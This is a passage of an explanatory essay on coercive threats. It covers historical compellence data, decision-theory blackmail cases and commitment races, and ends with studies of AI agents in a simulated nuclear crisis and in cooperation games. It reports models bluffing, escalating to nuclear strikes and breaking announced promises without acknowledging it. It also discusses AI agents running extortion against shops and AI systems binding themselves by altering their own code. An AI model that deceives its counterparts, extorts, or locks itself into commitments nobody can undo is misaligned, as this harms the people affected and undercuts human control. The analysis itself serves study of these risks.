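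The same pattern appears with nuclear weapons. Nuclear states that threatened non-nuclear ones succeeded in 6 of 33 cases (18%), compared with 46% of all other cases. The six successes were Soviet threats against France in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and American threats against the Dominican Republic in 1961 and against Haiti, Yugoslavia and Iraq in the 1990s. Sechser thinks only the 1956 threat plausibly invoked the use of nuclear weapons.

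Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion about nuclear weapons. Sechser notes that Beardsley and Asal found in 2009 that states with nuclear superiority tend to win their crises. In 2013, Sechser and Fuhrmann concluded from the compellent threats that nuclear states were no more successful than others. The same year, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail.

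These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig compared larger arsenals with smaller ones, while Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons at all makes a demand more effective. A state can also win a crisis without compelling anyone, for example by deterring its rival from seizing a city. Both results could therefore hold if nuclear weapons are much more useful for protecting what a state has than for taking what it wants. We would expect this from Schelling's theory, because few targets will believe that a state would start a nuclear war for a modest gain. The evidence is still thin, though, since coding a few cases differently would noticeably change a rate based on 33 threats.

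### Losses, gains and humiliation

One psychological explanation for why compellence is harder is that people mind losing something more than failing to gain it. A target that complies with a deterrent threat forgoes a gain, whereas one that complies with a compellent threat accepts a loss. Sechser lists this among four common explanations.

The effect isn't obvious, because punishment is also a loss. Suppose a piece of land is worth 30 to the target, punishment would be a loss of 100, and the target feels every loss twice as strongly as an equal gain. The target has a 20% chance of being punished if it refuses and no chance if it complies. The expected loss from punishment is 20, which the target feels as 40.

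- A target that is thinking of seizing the land would forgo a gain of 30. It prefers this to a felt loss of 40, so it holds back.
- A target that already has the land would lose 30 by giving it up, and would feel this as 60. It prefers a felt loss of 40, so it refuses.

A target that felt losses and gains equally would compare 30 with 20 in both situations and defy the threat each time. In this example, loss aversion therefore makes the deterrent threat more effective, without making the compellent threat less effective, because it doubles the weight of the punishment but not the weight of the forgone gain. The deterrent threat needs only a 15% chance of punishment to succeed, while the compellent threat needs 30%.

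Historical data cannot easily test this, because a state may feel that it owns something it does not hold, or may not yet feel that it owns a province it has just seized. In the 1950s, the United States threatened China to protect Taiwan. Lebow and Stein argued that to Beijing these threats were compellent, since they forced China to accept the division of its own country. China may have felt it was giving something up by holding back, but a researcher who looks only at who controlled the island would code the threats as deterrent.

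A threat can also provoke resistance by making compliance worse for the target. Art, quoted by Sechser, thought that compellence arouses the target's passions more directly than deterrence does because it inflicts pain and humiliation. Jakobsen adds that compliance requires a visible change, such as withdrawing an army, which may look like betrayal and lead to a leader's overthrow. Defiance can make even an unpopular leader more popular. In the notation used earlier, a public threat raises both the expected punishment and D, the target's loss from meeting the demand. The threat backfires if D rises by more than the expected punishment.

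In Sechser's data, threateners that mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres after making a demand succeeded in 81 of 162 cases (50%), while those that did neither succeeded in 6 of 48 (12.5%). This counts against the idea that shows of force usually provoke targets more than they frighten them. It doesn't rule out provocation, because the governments that mobilise are probably the ones most willing to fight, and their threats might have succeeded even more often if they had shown that willingness in a less humiliating way.

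Jakobsen's cases suggest one way to make it easier for a target to give in. He identifies seven exchanges in which the threatener combined a credible threat of quick defeat with a deadline, an assurance against further demands and some reward for compliance. All seven succeeded at least temporarily. The combination is hard to achieve because of what Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. The result also deserves some suspicion, because a threat is easier to describe as credible once it has worked.

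### Rewards and punishments in the laboratory

Experiments can avoid the selection problem because the experimenter decides who faces which incentive. James Andreoni, William Harbaugh and Lise Vesterlund tested rewards and punishments this way in *The Carrot or the Stick* (2003). One player, the proposer, decided how to divide a fixed sum with another, the responder. In one of the four versions, the responder could do nothing about the offer. In another, the responder could pay to increase the proposer's earnings; in a third, to reduce them; and in the fourth, to do either.

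The option to reward alone had little effect on how much proposers offered, the option to punish alone had some effect, and having both options had a large effect. Many responders spent money on rewards and punishments, although backward induction predicts that a selfish player would keep the money once the offer had been made. Proposers therefore had reason to take both possibilities seriously, even though responders could not bind themselves in advance.

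The result supports Schelling's view that threats and promises work better together, but the promise here was of a reward, not an assurance against punishment. A responder who could punish but not reward could already withhold punishment, so adding the option to reward gave the proposer another reason to be generous.

The proposers in this experiment were all told to give something up, and nobody was told to leave something alone. Cebul and colleagues' experiment on the disputed islands likewise used only a compellent demand. A direct test of Schelling's claim would vary whether players start with the money. Half would start with $10 and face a threatened fine unless they handed it over. The other half would see $10 on the table and face the same threatened fine if they took it. Both groups would gain the same amount by defying the threat and risk the same fine, so the selection of cases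 could not explain a difference in how often they complied.

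## When does extortion between AI agents pay, and should the target refuse?

Extortion is a compellent threat made to obtain a concession. The threatener would have no reason to prepare the threat if it could not influence the target. So far, threateners and targets have been people or states run by people, but they could also be AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals through actions such as sending messages and making payments. The theory of commitment also covers AI agents, but software could change what a threatener gives up by making a threat and how credible the threat is.

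*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) points out that computer programs are already easier to copy than human brains, and their behaviour is often easier to predict. An extortionist who has built one threatening agent can run a thousand copies of it at little extra cost. Anyone who obtains a copy of the target can test demands on it in private, then approach the real target with one that worked.

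Commitments that others can inspect exist only in simple forms. A program on a public blockchain can hold a deposit and forfeit it under conditions that anyone can read beforehand, much like the house buyer's bet. For an agent with general abilities, an inspectable commitment is only a possibility. The agent's owner would have to show that the published code is the code actually running, that nobody can replace it later, and that it will behave as described in untested situations. The last is especially hard to show for a large neural network, which contains no readable list of rules.

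Verifiable assurances are also only a possibility, and they could remove an obstacle to extortion. Suppose a thief steals a company's customer records and will certainly publish them unless the company pays. Publication would cost the company $100,000. If the company thinks there is a 70% chance that the thief will publish the records even after being paid, it will pay at most $30,000. If the thief could prove that payment would prevent publication, the company would pay up to $100,000. Such proof would give thieves more reason to steal records, as enforceable contracts would for blackmailers, although the same technology would help honest traders trust each other.

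Some assurances would be much harder to verify than others. A program might be able to show that it will erase its own copy of the records, but not that nobody copied them earlier. A promise not to launch an attack would be easier to check, at least if the attack depends on a program that the target can inspect.

### How many targets have to pay?

Suppose that many shops use AI agents to take orders. An extortionist's agent threatens to flood a shop with false orders unless it pays $10. The flood would cost the shop $100, and sending it would cost the extortionist $20. With q again standing for the probability that the target complies, extortion pays if the expected concessions exceed the expected cost of punishing plus the cost of preparation:

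qG > (1 − q)c + k

Writing the software costs $2,000, but the extortionist can then use it against any number of shops.

| Shops threatened | Preparation cost per shop | Share of shops that must pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | Cannot pay off |
| 100 | $20 | Cannot pay off |
| 1,000 | $2 | More than 73% |
| 10,000 | $0.20 | More than 67% |

With fewer than 200 targets, the extortionist loses money even if every shop pays. Copying makes the preparation cost per shop very small, but it cannot bring the share of shops that must pay below two-thirds, because each refusal still costs $20 to punish. If a flood cost the extortionist only $1, threatening 10,000 shops would be profitable if about 11% of them paid.

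Extortion can be profitable even when very few targets pay, if punishing those who refuse costs almost nothing. After a week, the WannaCry hackers had collected between 39 and 78 cents per infected computer, so they could have made a profit by then only if infecting each computer cost less than that.

Copies also let the extortionist punish every target when all of them refuse. The inspector with ten factories to control could close only one, but if each shop faces its own copy of the extortionist's agent, every shop that refuses can suffer a flood. Mass refusal still hurts the extortionist, because punishing 10,000 shops would cost $200,000.

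The targets may be copies of each other too. If a thousand shops use the same agent, they will probably all pay or all refuse, so q will be close to 1 or 0, and the extortionist can find out which by testing one shop. An agent that gives in too easily therefore puts every shop that uses it at risk, not just one as a clerk would.

### When does refusal protect the target?

If every target refuses, q is 0 and each threat costs the extortionist c + k, or $22 per shop when it threatens 1,000 shops. An extortionist that knows this in advance has no motive to prepare the threat.

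Refusal can help even if the extortionist cannot tell which shops will refuse. With 1,000 targets, extortion stops being profitable once about 27% refuse. The remaining shops then benefit from the others' refusal without taking any risk themselves. But if the extortionist can tell the shops apart, it will threaten only those that pay.

Refusing becomes more harmful to the target if some threateners misjudge it, or have committed themselves to threatening it whether or not it will pay. Suppose that agents that always pay are threatened in 50% of their encounters and lose 10 each time, for an average loss of 5 per encounter. An agent that refuses loses 100 each time it is threatened, so it does better than a payer only if it is threatened in fewer than 5% of its encounters.

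The same condition can be expressed as an error rate. If half of all encounters are with agents who would threaten a payer, refusing is better only if fewer than one in ten of those agents would also threaten a refuser.

| Would-be threateners who also threaten refusers | Refuser's average loss | Payer's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 5 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 10% | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | 10 | 5 |

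This assumes that threateners always carry out their threats. If they punish only 40% of refusals, a refuser loses 40 on average from each threat and can tolerate threats in up to 12.5% of encounters.

It also assumes that the demand stays at 10. A threatener that knows its target would rather pay than lose 100 has reason to demand 90. The payer's average loss then rises to 45, so refusing is better if refusers face threats in fewer than 45% of encounters. Refusal is hardest to justify when the demand is very small and the punishment would ruin the target.

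### Choosing a policy before the threat arrives

Yudkowsky and Soares use blackmail to argue for refusal as part of a general theory of rational choice. They compare three theories:

- Causal decision theory recommends the act that would bring about the best results.
- Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen.
- Functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a procedure, and asks which output would lead to the best results.

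Functional decision theory gives different advice when someone else can predict the agent's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators working on the same sum. If one had a different answer, we should expect the other to have it too. Likewise, they say, an agent that imagines deciding differently should also imagine that the predictor foresaw it.

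In a case called Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She can predict the agent's behaviour perfectly, and she runs the program only if she predicts the agent will pay. The agent then receives her blackmail letter.

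Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend paying, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, and so can safely blackmail agents that follow these theories. Such agents would pay beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse. An agent that follows functional decision theory doesn't need one. It compares being an agent that pays, which would lose $1,000, with being an agent that refuses, which would never have received the letter. It therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

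With a perfect predictor, no refuser ever receives the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also consider a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time. An agent with a policy of paying always loses $1,000. An agent with a policy of refusing loses $1,000,000 in 0.09% of cases, for an average of $900, so refusal is still slightly better. The break-even error rate is 0.1%. (The paper says that the agent would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but this must be a slip for 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusal would cost only $110 on average.)

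In XOR Blackmail, another case in the paper, the letter writer does not threaten any harm. An agent has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in only two situations: if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she won't. The letter explains this rule.

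Under evidential decision theory, she should pay, because learning that she had paid would mean that there were no termites. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it does. An agent that refuses loses $10,000 on average, while an agent that pays loses that plus $1,000 in the 99% of cases without termites, for an average total of $10,990.

Like functional decision theory, causal decision theory refuses to pay in this case, since payment cannot affect the termites. The two theories disagree in Mechanical Blackmail because, once the program is running, paying would prevent the harm.

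### Is it rational to refuse once the letter has arrived?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and published his criticisms on his blog. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who is certain never to face a similar situation again. He thinks it would be insane not to pay. He considers it irrelevant that people who refuse to pay are seldom blackmailed, because this person already has been and can no longer choose not to be. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

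Schwarz also disputes the claim that agents who follow functional decision theory do better, since this depends on which agents one compares. Take 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers in Mechanical Blackmail with an error rate of 0.09%. All the payers receive the letter, and together they lose $10 million. Only nine refusers receive it, but they lose $1 million each, or $9 million in total. Refusers lose less as a group, but each of those nine would have lost far less by paying once the letter arrived.

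Schwarz accepts comparing whole groups if the question is how an engineer should design an agent. Even then, he says, the best design depends on the environment, since someone might punish agents for using functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of objection by limiting their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. They admit they have no formal definition of fairness.

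An engineer could also make an agent refuse extortion by changing what the agent wants, without a new decision theory. Schwarz gives the example of a man so proud that he would rather ruin himself and his blackmailer than pay her. Refusing is his best act even under causal decision theory, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. But such an agent may also take revenge when that protects nobody.

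In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill objects that the argument confuses judging an act with judging a disposition. He argues that it may be best to be the sort of agent that refuses blackmail, even though refusing is the wrong act once the blackmail has happened. He uses a case called Bomb to illustrate the danger of confusing the two.

In the thought experiment Bomb, you choose between two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. Taking the left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor put the bomb there because she predicted you would take the right box. If she had predicted you would take the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions, and you will never meet another agent again. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box,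 because an agent that does so almost always finds it empty and saves $100. MacAskill replies that you can see the bomb, and that any plausible theory should recommend the best outcome when you know for certain what each choice will bring.

The decision theorist Abram Demski defended the recommendation in the comments on MacAskill's critique. He would judge a policy by the results expected before the agent learns which situation it is in. By that standard, taking the left-hand box saves $100 almost every time, with an almost negligible risk of death. He argues that describing a decision problem also requires saying how agents come to be in it, and that seeing the bomb is only one of the possible outcomes.

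MacAskill thought this standard would make agents ignore what they learn. He argued that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since discovered that she prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that the best policy, judged by the earlier odds, is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like. A policy can respond to new information, so his standard requires agents to ignore it only in unusual cases such as Bomb, where a predictor reacts to what the agent would do with that information.

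For the developer of an AI agent, much of this dispute is about what "rational" means. The developer chooses the agent's policy before any threat arrives, and all these writers could agree that refusal is sometimes the best policy. They disagree about whether the agent would later have a reason to abandon it. An agent that reasons causally and is free to revise its policy will pay when the letter arrives. A threatener that can predict this will ignore the agent's earlier announcement that it never pays. A policy of refusal therefore has the same credibility problem as Row's bare threat. To solve it, the agent must bind itself, value refusal for its own sake, or reason as functional decision theory recommends.

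Whether refusing helps the target also depends on how the threatener makes its predictions. MacAskill points out that a predictor might know only whether someone is English or Scottish, and rely on how people from each country usually choose. On his reading, functional decision theory would treat this as a mere correlation and give the same advice as causal decision theory. Demski suggested that defenders of functional decision theory could accept that result. An extortionist might similarly select AI agents by the company that made them. A single agent that reasons for itself would then gain no protection by refusing, because its decision doesn't affect the company's reputation. But a company that gives all its agents the same policy can protect them all, as long as extortionists learn what the policy is.

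### Who commits first?

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling had already advised potential targets to refuse early, by showing disbelief or obstinacy before the threatener commits itself. Once the sender can no longer withdraw the threat, being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good. Genuine ignorance or stubbornness may work better than pretence because it is more convincing, but if it doesn't convince the threatener in time, both sides lose.

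He also suggested keeping a threat off the agenda. If two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, one might threaten a punitive tariff on something else. The threat won't be effective if the other country's negotiators have no authority to discuss other goods. The owner of an AI agent could similarly allow it to pay only for items on an approved list. An extortionist would then gain nothing by threatening the agent, although it could still try to reach the owner.

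A threatener can use the same tactic by committing before the target does. It can commit to punishing anyone who refuses, regardless of any policy of refusal. The table shows this for an extortionist that threatens 1,000 shops, with the extortionist's payoff per shop first and the shop's second.

| | Extortionist threatens only shops that would pay | Extortionist threatens every shop |
|---|---|---|
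| Shop pays if threatened | 8, −10 | 8, −10 |
| Shop refuses | 0, 0 | −22, −100 |

If the shop first visibly commits to refusing, the extortionist would lose 22 by threatening it and nothing by leaving it alone, so it leaves the shop alone. If the extortionist first visibly commits to threatening every shop, the shop would lose 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so it pays. If both make these commitments before learning what the other has done, the extortionist loses 22 and the shop loses 100.

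*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the resulting contest, in which each side tries to bind itself first. Its simplest example is the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out the window forces the other to swerve, but if both do this at once, they crash.

Which side is first in such a race depends on what each side knows when it chooses. An agent that cares only about future consequences will adapt to any commitment it has already learned about, even one made to exploit it. Such an agent can therefore lose by learning more. This gives it a reason to commit early, while it knows little about the other side, but early commitments are more likely to be bad.

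Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide to resist bullying and punish it heavily, but define it differently. One treats any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are well-known rules for dividing a gain. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got.

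Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide 100 hours of computer time, and neither gets any if they fail. Agent A could use all 100 hours, but agent B could use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, which is about 67 hours for A and 33 for B. If A insists on 67 hours and B on 50, their claims add up to 117. Each thinks the other is demanding too much, and if both have bound themselves to punish excessive demands, they will fight even though neither set out to exploit the other.

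Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might handle this worse than people do. An AI system might bind itself completely by altering its own code, and others might find its commitment easier to believe. Some AI systems might also be hard to retaliate against, or have little reason to care about their reputation. People usually can't commit themselves so completely. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and points out how badly this could have gone if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

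These arguments describe what could happen, and Kokotajlo does not claim that disaster is the likely outcome. Agents also have reasons for restraint. In the example of the shops, an extortionist that commits to threatening everyone gains 8 from each shop that can still adapt and loses 22 on each shop that has already bound itself to refuse, so the commitment pays only if more than 73% of the shops can still adapt. A policy of refusal costs a shop nothing until someone threatens it. Schelling noted that the danger of both sides committing at once can discourage them from committing.

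He also observed that when a threat has failed, there is a stage before the punishment in which both sides would like to undo the commitment. Human threateners often leave themselves some way to back down. A program that nobody can stop, like the one in Mechanical Blackmail, removes this opportunity. Making commitments more reliable therefore makes threats more effective, but it also makes mistakes more costly. (Surrogate goals, which direct threats at something harmless, are one proposal for reducing the damage.)

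### Should an agent refuse every threat?

A policy of ignoring all threats would also make useful threats ineffective. Suppose one agent agrees to store another's data for a year, and each expects to gain 30. A month later, a third party offers the storage agent a deal that would make it 20 better off if it broke the contract. The customer can sue for damages, which would cost the storage agent 50. If suing would cost the customer more than it would recover, the prospect of a lawsuit is a threat by the definition used here.

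A storage agent that ignored this threat would break the contract. A customer who foresaw this would treat the agent like a firm that nobody can sue and would not sign, so both agents would lose their expected gain of 30.

The reasoning behind a policy of refusal can distinguish this case from extortion. Before either side has prepared anything, the target can ask whether it would want this kind of threat to influence it. The storage agent would, because there would otherwise be no contract, but the shop would not, because the extortionist would then have no reason to threaten it. This test also explains why it matters whether the target consented to a penalty in exchange for something it wanted or another agent just announced it.

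Many deterrent threats have no such agreement behind them. Suppose delivery agents A and B share a warehouse, and A threatens to block B's vans for a day if B takes the loading slot A is using. If B ignores the threat, A still wants to keep the slot, so it may lock the gate or take a slot from B before B can take A's. Refusing to be deterred therefore removes the threatener's motive less reliably than refusing extortion does, and it can start a fight that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

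An agent that refuses extortion but respects deterrence has to tell them apart, and a threatener may try to disguise extortion as deterrence. The extortionist might claim that the shop owes a monthly fee for protection against false orders, and call the flood a penalty for late payment. If the shop accepts only penalties it has agreed to, it would reject this claim, but it would also ignore the warehouse threat, since nobody agreed to that either. Vaguer rules, such as respecting reasonable claims, bring back the problem in Kokotajlo's example, in which two agents draw the line in different places.

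An agent known to give in to threats attracts people who want to harm it. If it is known to respond to promises, it attracts people who want to offer it something, and the main risk is that they won't pay. Suppose an agent is promised 15 for work that costs it 10. It should accept only if the chance of payment is more than two-thirds, but it can lose no more than 10. The target of a threat has no similar limit on its losses, because the threatener chooses the punishment.

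Other people could also offer an agent a reward for working against its owner. A rival might promise a shop's agent a discount on supplies if it reveals the names of the shop's customers. Even if the agent reveals them and receives the discount, the owner could be worse off.

A policy of accepting promises can also invite extortion disguised as a promise. Suppose a shop is already receiving a flood of false orders, and the sender offers to stop for $10. As with the gang and the shopkeeper, this is a promise only if the sender would have continued even with no prospect of payment. If the sender started the flood to sell relief from it, paying will encourage more floods. The sender therefore has an incentive to claim that it was flooding shops for fun.

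## How do present AI agents make and answer threats?

Extortion benefits the extortionist only if enough targets comply, and theory alone cannot predict how often AI agents will comply. Researchers have begun to study how agents treat threats and promises by having them play games against each other. These agents run on language models, which are systems trained on huge amounts of text to hold conversations and follow written instructions.

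### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google). Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

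On each turn, both players assess the situation and predict the other's next move. Then, at the same time, each publicly signals what it intends to do and chooses an action, which need not match the signal. Players choose from 30 actions described in words, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne gives each action a number from −95 to 1,000, which the players cannot see. The lowest-numbered action that uses a nuclear weapon against the enemy is at 450.

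Players win by gaining territory. The player who takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two players' actions, and a player who gets five points ahead wins at once. Any action at the level of a nuclear alert or above has a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that escalates it by one to three steps. Only the player who has the accident knows that the extra escalation was not deliberate. This resembles Schelling's account of limited war, in which neither side fully controls the danger.

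The signals were not commitments in Schelling's sense, because a player could not remove one of its own options or attach a penalty to breaking its word. Each signal also reached the opponent only after both players had acted, so a threat could affect only the opponent's choices on later turns. The threatener's record was the opponent's main reason to believe it.

GPT-5.2's actions were close to its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude was reliable at low levels of escalation, where 84% of its actions matched its signals. In the middle range, which includes the first use of nuclear weapons, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see this pattern in the record of recent turns but did not adapt to it.

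### How often did the threats work?

Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent took a less escalatory action on the next turn in 77 cases (27%). After a player had used nuclear weapons, the opponent de-escalated in 4 of 28 cases (14%), although another passage of the paper gives 18% for actions at or above the same threshold. Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance.

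The count of conditional threats doesn't quite show this. The other 208 cases include opponents who stayed at the same level as well as those who escalated, and an opponent can comply with a deterrent threat by staying at the same level. In one game, Claude warned Gemini that any nuclear launch against its territory would bring an overwhelming response. An opponent who kept fighting with conventional weapons would have complied with that threat but been counted as a failure. The 27% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often players de-escalated without being threatened.

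GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and Claude made 34, so the overall rate mostly reflects how opponents responded to GPT-5.2. It often threatened and then held back, and opponents came to discount what it said. But its threats preceded de-escalation about as often as Claude's did (27% compared with 29%). Either credibility made little difference in this game, or de-escalation on the next turn is too crude a measure to show its effect.

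Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a war. When Claude played a copy of itself, both sides rated each other as highly credible, and the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But GPT-5.2 and its copy also rated each other as highly credible, and their game ran for all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. With only one game of each kind, we can't tell how much the outcomes depended on the players' credibility and how much on what they were expected to do. GPT-5.2's opponents mostly expected it to show restraint, so they had little reason to treat it as a threat.

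### Did nuclear use compel anyone?

In Payne's reading, nuclear use worked as compellence and not as deterrence, because it gained territory even though it seldom made opponents back down. But the game's rules transferred territory automatically, so the target did not have to give way. In Claude's game against its copy, one side was 3.95 points behind on turn 5. On turn 7 it threatened the other side's cities, an action worth 850, while the other side chose an action worth 350. The trailing side won because of that gap, though its opponent had conceded nothing. This is closer to taking something by force, which Sechser distinguished from compliance.

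Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no player chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest action anyone took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which players chose 45 times (6.9% of the time). Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may make models able to learn escalation but not capitulation, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

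The set-up offers a simpler explanation. A player who made a concession would lose territory to any opponent who chose a higher action. Players were also told, depending on the scenario, that backing down would cause allies to defect, that the side that hesitated would be annihilated, or that defeat would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders. A player could therefore expect to suffer almost as much after complying (s in the earlier notation) as after refusing (p), so Schelling's theory also predicts refusal. A threatener could not guarantee that an opponent who withdrew would keep the rest of its territory, so the result provides little evidence of how an agent would answer a small demand backed by a believable assurance.

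Players also never told their opponents that an escalation had been unintended, even though accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and players were prompted to consider revealing them. Such a message might not have reassured an opponent, who could not have checked it, because a player who had escalated on purpose would also have had a reason to send it.

### Deadlines

Some scenarios ended on a fixed turn, and whoever held more territory won, while others could run for up to 40 turns. The winners differed sharply between the two types. The table excludes games between copies of the same model.

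| | Won and lost without a deadline | Won and lost with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 (100%) | 2–4 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 (0%) | 6–2 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 (25%) | 3–5 (38%) |

GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. Its highest action in a game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In a contest for mining rights that ended on turn 15, it was behind on the last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", then launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

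Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. On this view, training gave the model a high threshold for escalation, and the deadline was enough to overcome it. He accepts that he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. The game also gives players a reason to escalate on a known last turn, since threats of later retaliation cannot deter them when no turns remain. Both explanations may be right, because Claude's highest action was typically about 850 with or without a deadline, even though the last turn was the same for every player.

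One of these games shows how a record of bluffing can hurt both sides. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat against Gemini but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 signalled nuclear strikes, but under the rules Gemini could not see the signal in time, and it predicted an all-out conventional offensive. GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident turned them into a full strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2's only other strategic nuclear war also came from an accident, and Gemini was the only model to choose one deliberately.

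None of this shows that a threatener gains by giving its target a deadline, because the scenario imposed the time limit on both players. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, as Payne acknowledges. In one, the players read that success "requires decisive nuclear action", which is close to an instruction to use the weapons.

The number of games is also small. If deadlines made no difference and every game were independent, chance would produce a split as lopsided as Claude's about 6% of the time, and one as lopsided as GPT-5.2's about as often. The two results also overlap, because both include the six games between these models. Claude won all three without a deadline and lost all three with one. Payne expected newer versions to replace the three models shortly, and they have. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, was already several months older than its opponents.

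### Do agents keep their word?

Payne's players could threaten but had little to promise. Other experiments test whether agents do what they said they would when nothing forces them to. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models a series of one-round games for groups of three to five. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, the group splits the bill equally, so each diner gains by ordering an expensive meal, but all would be better off if everyone ordered a cheap one. Each model saw every player's public announcement, including one made in its own name, and then chose privately.

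On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. In games with only two possible actions, they did so in more than 70% of the cases where they could gain by it. Most of their written reasoning did not acknowledge that they were breaking a promise.

The 56.6% figure should not be read as a rate of dishonesty, because the researchers assigned the announcements and a model may have treated its own as just another fact about the game. A model can also keep its word for selfish reasons. If it had announced that it would order the expensive meal, doing so also gave it the highest payoff. Each game had one round and no penalty for breaking an announcement, so backward induction predicts that a selfish player will ignore its own announcement.

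A second experiment by the same researchers, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removed some of these doubts. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw the others' announcements and then acted. How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game.

| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
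|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15% (the least effort in the group sets everyone's reward) | 97% (the diners split the bill) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (the least effort in the group sets everyone's reward) | 62% (one player must pay or all lose) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% (a lake collapses if the group overfishes) | 99% (a bar is fun only if under half the group goes) |

Incentives explain part of this pattern. If the least effort in the group sets everyone's reward, an agent gains nothing by working harder than the others, so everyone benefits from knowing what the rest will do. An honest announcement in that game is like a warning and needs no commitment. In the restaurant game, each agent would like the others to order the cheap meal while it orders the expensive one, so a promise to order the cheap meal does need a commitment, and words alone did not provide it.

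In the games where agents broke their word most, their private plans included more than 90% of the breaches. But in the game where one player must pay, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's breaches followed its plan, so it had apparently meant to keep most of the announcements it broke. The plans are text that the models generate, and may not reveal how a model reached its choice.

Some broken announcements hurt no one. In the restaurant game, GPT-5.2's agents announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, and each earned 2 points a round. Llama's agents broke their word just as often, but announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones, so each earned almost 3. The Llama agents' announcements were useless as promises, but they did better as a group than a group that had reasoned selfishly.

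Repetition sometimes made agents more honest. Claude's agents all broke their word in the first round of the restaurant game, but only 6% did so in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. This fits Myerson's argument that later rounds can make good behaviour worthwhile, though Shi and colleagues note that it could also be a response to the prompts' wording. In the game where one player must pay, however, GPT-5.2's agents' rate of breaking their word rose from 10% to more than 30% as they learned that others would volunteer.

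When the researchers mixed models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as mere talk. This produced gaps in earnings in the first round that had not closed after ten rounds. The agents were making announcements rather than threats, but the same mismatch could make threats fail. A company might deploy an agent that always does what it says, and another company's agent might ignore its threats because its own usual partners bluff. Both sides would then suffer a punishment that the target would have avoided if it had known the threat was real.

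Unenforced messages can still affect how AI agents play. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), four small models played repeated two-player games. When they could exchange a one-sentence message beforehand, they changed their action from one round to the next 18.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% without messages. Steadier play is easier to predict but not necessarily more cooperative.

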